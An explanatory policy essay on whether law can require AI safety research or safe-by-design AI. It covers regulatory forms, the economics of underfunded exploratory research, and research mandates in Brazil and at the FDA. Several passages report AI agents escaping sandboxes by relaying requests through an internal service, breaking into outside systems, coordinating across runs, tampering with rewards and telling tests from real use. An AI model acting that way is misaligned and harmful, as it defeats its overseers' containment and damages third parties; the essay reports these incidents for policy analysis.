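# Requiring AI safety research and safe-by-design AI through regulation

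## What would it mean to require safety research or safe design by law?

AI safety regulation is the set of legal duties that governments place on companies to stop artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. So far, most of these duties concern plans, tests and reports. A government could go further and order companies to research how to make AI safe, or to build AI that is safe by design, meaning that its safety comes from how it is built and not only from tests or filters added afterwards. Such a mandate, a duty backed by a penalty, would fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Safety practice at these companies was still largely voluntary at the start of 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Twelve companies had published or updated plans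 in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of that practice into law.

### How developers build a frontier model

Programmers write conventional software line by line, so an inspector can in principle read the line that causes a fault. By contrast, developers train frontier models on an enormous amount of text, images and code. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it, until the model has picked up the patterns in that material.

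Developers build an AI model in stages. Before training, they clean the data and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Pre-training then runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the outputs developers want more of. This kind of training also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers alternate post-training with testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then turn the model into a product by adding filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Often they also add software that lets the model plan, use tools and operate a computer, which makes it an AI agent. After releasing it to the public or only to their own staff,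 developers monitor it for problems and use what they find to inform later updates.

Developers can do safety work at any of these stages. They increasingly combine measures so that one catches what another misses, a strategy that the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. An inspector at a frontier developer will find plenty of records, but none of the stages produces an explanation of why the finished model behaves as it does. Researchers still understand little of what happens inside the model, and results on tests before release do not reliably predict its behaviour in use.

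### Research, testing and design

A law about safety could apply to research, testing or design. Research means finding out something nobody yet knows, while testing means answering a question somebody has already specified. A design duty governs how a company builds its AI systems.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the developer Anthropic, describes safety research, testing and a design measure aimed at reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect the reward for a task without doing the task. To learn how a model would turn out without protection against it, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained one on 80 environments that a model could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside parties' systems and tampered with its own reward. This was research, and no one could have written its findings into a rule beforehand.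 Anthropic also tested its released models in the same simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree. As a design measure, Anthropic added a new condition to training. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty, and let repaired ones back in only after a new certification.

An official can describe in advance how to comply with a testing or design duty, but this is harder for a duty to do research. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) considered requiring frontier developers to study the risks of their systems. They concluded that the wording of such a duty should stay fairly abstract, because experts agree on some promising research directions but hardly at all on their relative importance or how to pursue them. They thought a law could be more specific about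 practices that make research possible, such as giving outside researchers access to models.

Research projects also differ in how likely they are to succeed. Incremental safety research improves methods already in use, for instance by making a classifier better at spotting escape attempts, and its funders can expect something usable. Exploratory safety research will probably fail but would matter greatly if it succeeded. For example, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme for building AI with a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour. If twenty independent projects each have a one-in-twenty chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. That may be well worth the money, but on average nineteen of the twenty teams will have no success to show an inspector.

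Funders often call such work "high-risk research", meaning that the project may come to nothing. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, "high-risk" describes AI systems whose use could harm people's safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants. A system or project can be high-risk in one sense but not the other. Calling the research "exploratory" avoids confusing the two.

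### Five forms of command

A law can order a company to disclose information, spend money, run a test, reach a result or use a particular method. Regulators group such orders into broader classes. A process requirement obliges a company to plan, assess, document or report, without fixing the outcome; a presentation by the regulation scholar Coglianese gives the example "Engage in threat and risk analysis". A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method open, as when a building code requires that everyone can get out within a set time. A design standard would instead prescribe the number and width of the doors. A spending order sets only what the company must put in. An order to test is a process requirement if the company need only run the test and file the result, but it works as a performance standard if the company may not release the product until it passes.

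US policy has long favoured performance standards. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) recounts that Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued and President Bush kept, tells agencies to specify performance objectives rather than behaviour wherever feasible. This lets companies look for cheaper or better ways to comply. But the regulator has to be able to measure the result, or companies will satisfy the letter of the rule and evade its purpose. Where nobody can measure the result well and no single method suits every company, regulators tend to settle for process requirements. Food processors, chemical plants and offshore drillers, for example, must analyse their own hazards and write their own plans, though some treat this as mere paperwork.

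### One rule written five ways

Suppose a legislature wants to ensure that an AI agent never acts outside its test environment. Developers measure their agents' hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated computer system, usually with some of the normal safeguards off. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got out of such a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, as OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It is unclear whether existing law covers such events. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that European investigations could open in December,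 with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment at all.

| Command | Possible wording | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publish a containment plan and report every escape within a fixed number of days | Whether the plan and reports exist, and whether the logs hold escapes that the company left out |
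| Spend | Devote a fixed share of staff time or computing power to research on containment | Accounts, staff lists and computing records |
| Test | Before each series of runs, have the model try to break out under supervision | The protocol, the transcript and the outcome, or a repeat of the trial |
| Reach a result | No agent may touch an outside system | Network traffic, and complaints from outsiders |
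| Use a method | Run such tests only in a sandbox without internet access, under a monitor that can stop them | The configuration of the sandbox and the monitor |

A duty to disclose covers only what the developer has noticed. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company didn't find its incidents until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what was happening.

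A company's total spending is easy to measure, but deciding how much of it counts as safety work is hard. Schuett and colleagues suggest that government safety institutes might set out key research areas and perhaps the relative resources each should get. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and an accountant could classify all of that work as containment, or very little of it. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where its incidents happened. A company could therefore have met a generous spending quota and still left the same gap.

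Testing would have helped more, at least in Anthropic's case, where a misconfigured environment had a live internet connection that nobody knew about. Anthropic now asks its partners to let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape, with the internet disconnected and a person watching closely. An inspector could attend such a test. But OpenAI had also tested and validated its sandbox, and its agents still escaped by chaining together flaws that were unknown at the time, so a sandbox that passes a test may still have a way out that the tester missed.

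The wording of a required result matters a good deal. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500, so those months would have met a standard that allowed one in 10,000. A standard of zero would have counted them as a breach, which a single log entry can prove. Compliance with that standard is harder to prove. Even if all 141,006 runs had been clean, a regulator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about one in 47,000, assuming that the runs were independent and that later runs resembled them. OpenAI's agents were passing each other tips across separate runs, so their runs were not independent.

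A rule that requires a specific method is the easiest kind to inspect. Anthropic's practices for its partners read almost like a draft regulation: no internet by default, access keys kept outside the sandbox, a configuration check before every evaluation, and live monitoring that ends a run when the agent strays. But details of the setup can make such a rule ineffective. OpenAI had cut its sandboxes off from the internet but let them reach an internal service for installing software, which did have internet access. The agents got that service to pass their requests along. An inspector using a checklist might well have recorded that the sandboxes had no internet connection.

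All of this concerns how the agent is contained. Anthropic at first judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A month later, it also blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task and their tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers altered the transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation. A legislature might reasonably prefer to require agents that do not attack outsiders even when they have the access to do so. It could require that result but could not prescribe a method for achieving it, because nobody has one that works reliably.

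### Where "safe by design" comes from

Chemical engineers had worked out the idea half a century earlier. In 1974 a temporary pipe failed at a plant in Flixborough, England, and 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapour escaped and exploded. The blast killed 28 people and would have killed far more on a weekday, according to the US National Society of Professional Engineers. Until then the industry had dealt with such hazards by adding interlocks, procedures and emergency plans. In a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British company ICI, proposed removing the hazard instead. Engineers could use a less dangerous substance, keep less of it, run the process under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that less could go wrong.

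The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, supported his argument. The chemical that escaped was an intermediate, made only to be turned into something else, and the plant stored it for convenience. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the plant had used the chemical as it was made, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, instead of the roughly one hundred tons that the tank released. Within a year, many companies had cut or eliminated their stocks of such intermediates.

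Kletz did not think every hazard could be eliminated. He expected alternative processes to take time to develop and often to be impossible, and he opposed a ban on large stocks of hazardous materials. Petrol is the standard example of a hazard that can't be removed, because people buy it for the same flammability that makes it dangerous. Engineers also call a plant inherently safer with respect to a particular hazard, because a change that removes one hazard may add another.

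Most of the protections around a frontier model resemble the interlocks and alarms. Filters and monitors have to work at the moment of danger, and the sandbox is a containment wall. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data and weeding out training tasks that reward cheating come closer to Kletz's idea. The petrol problem applies here too, because an agent that is good at finding security holes can find them for attackers as well as defenders. A chemical inspector can measure what is in the tank, but no one can yet measure from a model's weights how ready it is to break into someone else's computer.

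### Known methods and missing ones

Methods that developers already have would have helped considerably in July 2026. OpenAI later found that its ordinary product setup cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Neither was in use during the tests that led to the break-in. A law requiring developers to extend such measures to internal testing would be enforceable today, and inspectors would know what to look for.

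Many researchers doubt that this will be enough for more capable systems. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can reveal failures but never rule them out, and that a system able to recognise a test could behave well until the test ends. *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that models now more often tell tests from real use, which makes the second worry less speculative. Dalrymple and colleagues also judged that extensive work on the underlying problem had produced no convincing solution. Anthropic is more hopeful that tighter controls and continued research can overcome the kind of failure it reported, though it acknowledges that future incidents may have different causes from past ones. If the doubters are right, the methods a government can most easily enforce will not be enough, and if it orders companies to find better ones, its inspectors will have very little to check.

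## Why is exploratory safety research underfunded, and why is it hard to require?

Developers pay for a good deal of safety research that the law doesn't require. Before requiring more, a government would want to know what research they leave out and why. Trout (2025) argued in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the market probably supplies too little exploratory research in particular. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI products and proposes compulsory insurance as part of the remedy, but the diagnosis is standard economics and does not depend on that proposal.

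### Benefits that the developer cannot keep

Some safety work pays for itself. Chatbots that make up facts annoy users, and banks hesitate to use them for important work, so a developer that fixed this would gain a large advantage. Trout expects competition to produce plenty of research on frequent, visible faults like this one. Similarly, AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recounts how Volvo bet on safety while other car makers competed on horsepower and design, and became one of the best-known car brands in the world.

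An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer, so customers have less reason to pay for preventing one than to pay for a seat belt, which protects the buyer. Catastrophes would also be rare, so customers comparing two models have no track record to go by. Trout concludes that preventing them brings no clear or reliable commercial advantage. The costs of prevention come early and the benefits late, which is awkward for a start-up that is losing money and has promised its investors rapid growth.

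A serious accident would hurt the developer's competitors too. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, not only the plant's owner. AI companies likewise share a reputation, so each benefits from the others' precautions and is tempted to let the others pay for them. The nuclear operators eventually built an effective system for policing one another, but only after the accident and under a federal regulator that could revoke their licences.

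Research results are also easy to copy. Economists use the term "spillovers" for benefits that go to people who didn't pay for them, and they consistently find more spillovers from ideas and algorithms than from physical assets. If one developer discovered how to build provably safe AI, its rivals could read the paper or hire the people who wrote it, since California doesn't enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. The developer that made the discovery would have paid the whole cost before anyone knew whether the idea worked. Governments fund basic science with grants for the same reason.

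Findings from capability research also reach competitors, but companies still invest heavily in it because the returns are more predictable. More data and computing power reliably produce better models, and even a short lead attracts customers and investors. Incremental safety research has some of the same appeal. Trout's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Companies have refined this method for years, and it is central to the products they sell. A new way of building AI, by contrast, would need scientific breakthroughs before it earned any money. Trout thinks there are probably breakthroughs to find, since several branches of safety research are only a few years old.

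Competition between developers adds to the problem. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms join the race, each devotes a smaller share to safety. A firm may keep racing even when the expected value of the prize is negative, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt it whether or not it dropped out. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The Chicago model also suggests that developers may welcome a mandate, since each could take more care without losing ground if its rivals had to do the same.

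### How much developers spend

Developers do not publish comparable accounts of their safety spending, so the available figures are rough. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) estimates that AI companies put "tens to hundreds of times more" into capability than into safety. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. If OpenAI spent 20 to 200 times as much on capability as on safety, about $25 million to $240 million of that went to safety.

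Total spending has risen greatly since then. OODA Loop's *Frontier AI Lab Dynamics* cites a projection that OpenAI will burn through $14 billion in 2026, and says Anthropic's bill for computing power from SpaceX's data centres alone is $1.25 billion a month. Neither figure shows how much goes to safety. Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* roughly estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

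Because AI companies disclose so little, outsiders have also tried counting publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post, used a language model to classify 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind by their titles. Safety's share had been growing at OpenAI and shrinking at Anthropic, which surprised the blogger, given the two companies' reputations. But Anthropic's share may have shrunk because its product teams started writing more, and a blog post can represent a week's work or a year's.

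Even an exact spending figure would not show that spending was too low, so Trout cites a survey of machine learning researchers. In it, 70% wanted safety research prioritised "more" or "much more", compared with 68% a year earlier. The survey also tested two descriptions of safety research, one of which included biased AI among its examples. The share who wanted more research was about the same under both descriptions, but fewer chose "much more" when the examples included bias. Trout infers that the researchers see catastrophic risks as the most neglected area, which is plausible. But neither the survey nor the spending ratio separates exploratory from incremental work, so the claim that exploratory research in particular is underfunded rests mostly on the economic argument.

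A legislature that accepted the argument might be tempted to fix the share that each company spends on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, offer a way to work out what a fixed share would achieve. In their model, a developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, with these results:

- performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β
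- safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β describe how strongly each kind of work responds to extra computing power. The exponent θ describes how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. A high θ means a large safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of a system's safer version.

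If the developer multiplies its budget by c and keeps the shares the same, safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose, for illustration, that α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5. Multiplying the budget by 16 then halves the odds of avoiding a disaster. If the odds began at 9 to 1, they fall to 4.5 to 1, and the chance of a disaster rises from 10% to about 18%, even though the developer still spends the same share on safety. If θ were 0.5, the same growth would double the odds and cut the chance of a disaster to about 5%. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models, and exploratory research is partly an attempt to lower it.

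### Two projects that cost $100 million

The difference between what society gains and what the company keeps matters even more when the company chooses the project. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Exploratory project | Incremental project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of success | 5% | 90% |
| Value to society if it succeeds | $10 billion | $200 million |
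| Expected value to society | $500 million | $180 million |
| Share that the company keeps | 10% | 60% |
| Expected return to the company | $50 million | $108 million |

The exploratory project would be much better for society, but the company expects to lose $50 million on it and to make $8 million on the incremental one. If a law requires the company to spend $100 million on safety, the company will therefore choose the incremental project. It would have carried out that project anyway, so the law adds paperwork but no safety research.

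Raising the requirement to $200 million might not help. The company would look for another incremental project, and would prefer even a poor one to the exploratory project as long as it expected to lose less than $50 million on it. A tax credit that covered both kinds of research equally would not change which kind the company preferred.

The law could instead require the exploratory project specifically. If the company has only $100 million to spend, a fine of more than $58 million would make it switch. But the official would have to know that the chance of success is about 5%. If it were 0.5%, the expected value to society would be $50 million, half the project's cost, and the requirement would waste money. The exploratory project is the better choice for society only if its chance of success exceeds 1.8%, and someone reading a research proposal probably couldn't tell a 1% chance from a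 3% chance with much confidence.

### What an inspector can observe

Regulators normally avoid such guesses by specifying a result and checking whether the company has reached it. With exploratory research, they would have to describe a discovery before anyone had made it. They can describe the problem, for example that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's behaviour outside tests. But an order to solve it by a set deadline would be either impossible to obey or so loosely worded that almost any report would satisfy it. The inspector could then only check whether the company had made an honest effort.

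When an exploratory project fails, it is hard to tell whether the company really tried. Suppose that half of all companies seriously attempt the exploratory project and the other half only pretend to. All of the pretenders fail, but so do 95% of the serious companies. If an inspector sees a company fail, the probability that it was pretending rises only from 50% to just over 51%. With the incremental project, a failure would raise it to about 91%, because serious companies rarely fail. An inspector who punishes failure will therefore drive companies towards incremental projects, but companies can do nothing if failure is excused.

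A regulator could learn more from many projects than from one. If sixty independent projects each had a 5% chance of success with honest effort, the chance that all of them would fail is under 5%, so sixty failures would be good grounds to suspect a lack of honest effort. At $100 million each, however, those projects would cost $6 billion, and their results might take a decade.

The inspector could instead look at the work itself, by reading the logs and talking to the researchers. But the inspector would then have to decide what counts as safety research, which is difficult, as it was with the engineers whom Anthropic moved to security work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better behaved and also much easier to sell. Trout observes more generally that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. For example, a team that reduces a chatbot's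 mistakes for a bank can truthfully describe its work as safety research.

This overlap can also defeat the purpose of the duty. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan found that committing to a constant share for safety before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also advances capability. If it does, computing power that the law reserves for safety may help bring forward the systems that the research is supposed to make safe.

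Companies that must meet a target will also have reasons to stretch the definition. Arbel (2025) recognised in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, an earlier draft of the article with Eyal-Cohen, that tax officials would struggle to tell genuine safety work from "safety-washing". The draft suggests requiring detailed documentation, using industry benchmarks as they emerge, and drawing on the US tax authority's experience in assessing research claims. Documentation can show that the work took place and who did it, but it is less useful for showing that the company would not have done the same work for commercial reasons, which is what matters in the two-project example.

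Regulators would be making these judgements about people who know more than they do. Schuett and colleagues point out that developers employ many of the world's leading safety researchers, pay far higher salaries than other research institutions and can give their staff unrestricted access to their models. A company that doesn't want to pursue an idea can argue at length that it wouldn't work, and regulators may be unable to tell whether this is an expert opinion or an excuse.

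### How well experts judge research proposals

Hiring independent experts would narrow that gap if the experts could agree on which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often they do. Its main purpose was to test whether AI models can judge safety research, which required human scores for comparison. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written proposals, modeled on real proposals for projects that would take one or two people about four months. Each proposal had four scorers, who rated it from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

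Before the discussions, two researchers choosing between the same two proposals agreed 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Afterwards, researchers agreed with people outside their own pair 49% of the time, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements made with strong confidence after the discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores also differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimated human agreement at 77%. The best AI model they tested matched the human verdict on 60% of those pairs, so a regulator couldn't simply delegate the task to AI.

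Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work on the subject. A careful reviewer could avoid most of these mistakes. But in 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations, and in 21% they gave different weight to a project's importance, novelty and chance of success. More careful reading would not settle these disagreements, which would probably be more common with exploratory research, where there is less evidence.

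The study was small, and its researchers came from only two organisations. They also judged proposals, and finished research may be easier to assess. But a regulator enforcing a research duty would often have to decide at the proposal stage, before the company has spent the money. If one examiner rejected a company's plan, the company could ask for a second opinion and, based on these figures, would have a fair chance of getting a different answer.

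### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Companies can commit a set amount of resources to safety research, which avoids having to judge the quality of the research. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over the four years. This was exploratory research, and few companies have made such a specific public commitment to it.

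Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Trout describes it as the company's only team dedicated to the technical problems of keeping future superhuman systems safe and under control. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. The team had still published research, including a study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

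The promise was also less precise than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, but the company's total kept growing. If the total tripled every year, for illustration, the promised amount would be about 7% of it after one year and 2% after two. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the 20% over the four years. If a team had received very little after ten months, OpenAI could have been breaking its promise or following a schedule that left most of the computing power until the end.

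A statute could fix these defects by defining the base, setting an amount for each quarter and requiring the company to keep records of who used which chips. It could also let an official inspect those records and fine the company for a shortfall. OpenAI's staff and the press had to work out what had happened from private conversations, and nobody outside the company could make it keep its promise.

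OpenAI's 20% figure was still useful because it let journalists show that the company fell short. They couldn't have done so if it had promised only to take the control of superhuman AI seriously. But a law setting the same requirement would enforce only the quantity. A company could comply by giving the full 20% to a safety team and then telling it to work on the reliability of next year's product.

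### Broad duties and independent reviewers

Schuett and colleagues discussed this problem under "prioritizing research on risks posed by AI", one of nine safety practices for which they asked how detailed a legal requirement should be. The practice includes research on alignment, evaluation and the inner workings of models, as well as developing new ways to assess and reduce risk. They would keep the duty fairly abstract and let government safety institutes name the important areas. Companies, universities and civil society would have considerable freedom to choose their methods, because they have most of the expertise. Standard-setting bodies could write more detailed rules for practices that support research.

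Part of their case for this approach is that a company that must meet a broad principle has some reason to look for better or cheaper ways of meeting it. If a rule prescribes particular measures, the company will implement those and has little reason to invent others. This argument is strong for exploratory research, since a detailed list of approved projects would contain only ideas that somebody had already had.

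One objection to broad duties is that companies will interpret them in whatever way suits them. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' interests differ from the public's, but they think companies might also follow the wording of a precise rule while ignoring its purpose. They therefore propose combining broad duties with close supervision. Regulators would have powers to investigate and correct what companies do, and might keep staff permanently in developers' offices. Independent third parties would check the companies' main claims. The requirements would become more specific as good practices became clearer and regulators gained experience.

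Under such supervision, even a vague duty could change what companies do. Each year, a developer would have to write down what it is trying to discover, why the attempt might fail, and how many people and how much computing power it has assigned. A reviewer with access to staff and records would then compare the plan with what happened and publish the findings. In the superalignment case, such a reviewer could have seen within a few months whether the team was getting its computing power. Managers are less likely to cancel the work quietly if they know someone will ask about it. A reviewed commitment might also influence rivals, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that competitors should slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course.

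Much depends on whether reviewers can assess safety research well. Schuett and colleagues assume that it is much easier to assess a company's safety practices than to prescribe them, but the low agreement in TASTE casts some doubt on this for research. However, reviewers may only need to recognise sham proposals rather than rank good ones, and the evidence on that is more encouraging. When Baig and colleagues looked at confident judgements in which the two proposals were at least two points apart, agreement rose to 83% for proposals on the same question and 79% for proposals on different ones. The 83% figure comes from fewer than twenty comparisons, so the true rate could easily be quite different.

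The two-project example also becomes easier to handle. A reviewer can ask whether the company would have funded every project on its list for commercial reasons alone, instead of estimating whether the exploratory project has a 1% or a 5% chance of success. Product plans, budgets and interviews can provide much of the evidence. If the company would have funded them all anyway, it has done no exploratory research, whatever it calls the projects.

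Reviewers would need to be chosen with some care. Most qualified people have worked for the developers, hope to do so or depend on them for access, and Schuett and colleagues warn regulators about capture by the industry. Even an honest panel will tend to turn down unusual ideas if it approves only what most of its members find promising, because experts' expectations differ most about such ideas. For exploratory research, it would make more sense to let a project count when one or two reviewers think it could work and the rest agree only that the attempt is serious.

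## What happened when laws ordered companies to fund or carry out research?

For more than twenty years, Brazil has required oil and electricity companies to pay for research. The United States orders drug and chemical companies to carry out particular studies. These laws show how companies behave when research is a legal duty, and several proposals for AI closely resemble them.

### Oil companies in Brazil

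Brazilian oil exploration contracts require a company with a highly productive field to spend 1% of the field's gross revenue on research and development. The *Booklet for Best Practices for oil and gas companies and technology partners* (2022), from the industry institute IBP, traces this clause to the reform of Brazil's oil industry in the late 1990s, when officials worried that a more commercial Petrobras, the national oil company, would stop investing in research. By 2024 the clause had raised more than 34.4 billion reais, according to *A Cláusula Compulsória de PD&I da ANP como Instrumento Estratégico*, by Lopes, Silva Neto and Costa.

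The contracts also limit who can do the research. Mayer Brown's *Brazil Energy Journal* (2022) explains that under the older contracts, at least half of the money must go to universities and other accredited institutions. The company can spend the rest at its own Brazilian facilities or give it to Brazilian firms. The oil regulator, ANP (2023), listed 1,040 accredited research units at 188 institutions, so the required spending has funded a large research network outside the oil companies.

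*Oil sector and technological development* (2018) is the most detailed evaluation, based on 73 interviews with people in the sector and a survey of 156 project coordinators. It found that the clause had strengthened Petrobras's contribution to technology, brought in new participants and boosted scientific research. It also found that small technology firms played only a minor role and that the clause did little to improve cooperation between oil companies and their suppliers. But interviews and surveys can't show how much the companies would have spent without the clause, and project coordinators have reason to favor a clause that funds their projects. Lopes and colleagues still describe systematic evaluations as scarce.

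The clause was partly meant to strengthen Petrobras, since ANP lists increasing and securing the budget of the company's research centre among the clause's aims. There is less evidence that the research served wider public purposes. ANP counted 13.7% of the value of projects that companies submitted in 2024, or 1.9 billion reais, as falling under the government's priority themes. That amount was nearly double the 2023 figure.

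### Electricity companies in Brazil

Auditors have looked more closely at the electricity industry. A law passed in 2000 requires most power producers, grid operators and distributors to put 0.5% to 1% of net revenue into research. The companies spend 40% of this money on their own projects, supervised by the electricity regulator, Aneel, and pay the other 60% to the state.

Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, examined the scheme in 2020 and 2021. It found that from 2011 to 2019 the companies spent 5.25 billion reais on their own projects, 10% more than fell due in those years. But they had spent far too little before 2011, and the interest on that shortfall kept growing. At the end of 2019 they still had 3.1 billion reais to spend, 1.7 billion of it overdue. The unspent balance had risen every year since Aneel introduced penalties for late spending in 2016.

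Aneel judges each project after the company has finished it. It scores the project's originality, applicability, relevance and costs from 1 to 5, and refuses to recognise some of the spending if the final score is below 3. The rules allow 120 days for this, but in a random sample of 60 project files, the auditors found that reviews took 891 days on average and none met the deadline. One company sent in its documents in November 2013 and heard back in May 2020. Aneel had twelve people to review the projects and run an energy-efficiency programme, and they tracked about 6,000 projects in an Excel spreadsheet.

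The auditors also read the project titles and found several projects that solved only a company's internal problems, including a remote call centre, a single login system and a way to update customer records automatically. They did not consider such projects illegal in themselves. According to the audit, *Programa de P&D da ANEEL* (Castro, Cassiolato and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that companies gave priority to their own problems and took a short-term view. We would expect this from the example of the two $100 million projects.

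Guedes (2010) analysed Aneel's project database and surveyed the managers of the companies' research programmes. The companies had used 35% of the resulting solutions, mostly to make incremental improvements to their processes. Guedes nevertheless judged the policy effective. Aneel told the auditors that about 10,000 researchers had taken part over twelve years, publishing some 4,900 papers and earning 1,637 postgraduate qualifications. The companies had also applied for 345 patents or other intellectual property rights. Training so many people would be a considerable achievement in a field as small as AI safety.

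Aneel measured success by the share of finished projects whose products had come into use and the share of new projects in the last stages before sale. Both measures favoured incremental work. Congress had also amended the law in 2015 to give priority to results with a practical application. That aim is sensible for an electricity grid, but a serious attempt at a new way of building AI would probably count as a failure under such measures.

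### Studies that drug companies must carry out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to study a particular question about a drug, either when it approves the drug or later. The company may have to investigate a serious risk, test the drug in children, or confirm that a drug approved on early evidence helps patients. Each study has deadlines for submitting the plan, completing the study and submitting the final report. The company must report its progress every year, and the FDA can take action if the company falls behind without good cause.

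At the end of September 2024, companies had 1,636 required studies open, and 30% were behind schedule, according to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. The 30% figure understates delays in one way, because 616 of the studies were on schedule only in the sense that they weren't due to start yet. Of the remaining 1,020, 48% were behind. However, a count of open studies leaves out those that companies have already finished, so it is fairer to follow the studies that the FDA required in a single year. The report also covers studies that companies agreed to in writing but were not legally required to do.

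| Status in September 2024 of studies set in fiscal year 2018 | Required by law (316 studies) | Agreed voluntarily (100 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 35% | 69% |
| Released from the duty | 20% | 13% |
| Delayed | 24% | 10% |
| Not yet due to start, in progress or awaiting FDA review | 21% | 8% |

Companies are more likely to agree to studies they know they can finish, while the FDA's requirements include many that are hard to carry out, so comparing the two does not show that legal force makes companies slower. More than half of the required studies that were behind schedule in 2024 were in children. The FDA also counts a study as delayed even if it misses the original timetable for a good reason, such as trouble finding enough patients.

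Companies eventually finish most studies. When Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in September 2007, the agency's drug centre had 1,553 studies outstanding, some required and some voluntary. By the end of 2024, companies had fulfilled 72% of them, the FDA had released companies from 26%, and 28 studies were still open, according to the FDA's *Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. The FDA usually released companies because a study was no longer feasible or useful or because the company had withdrawn the drug.

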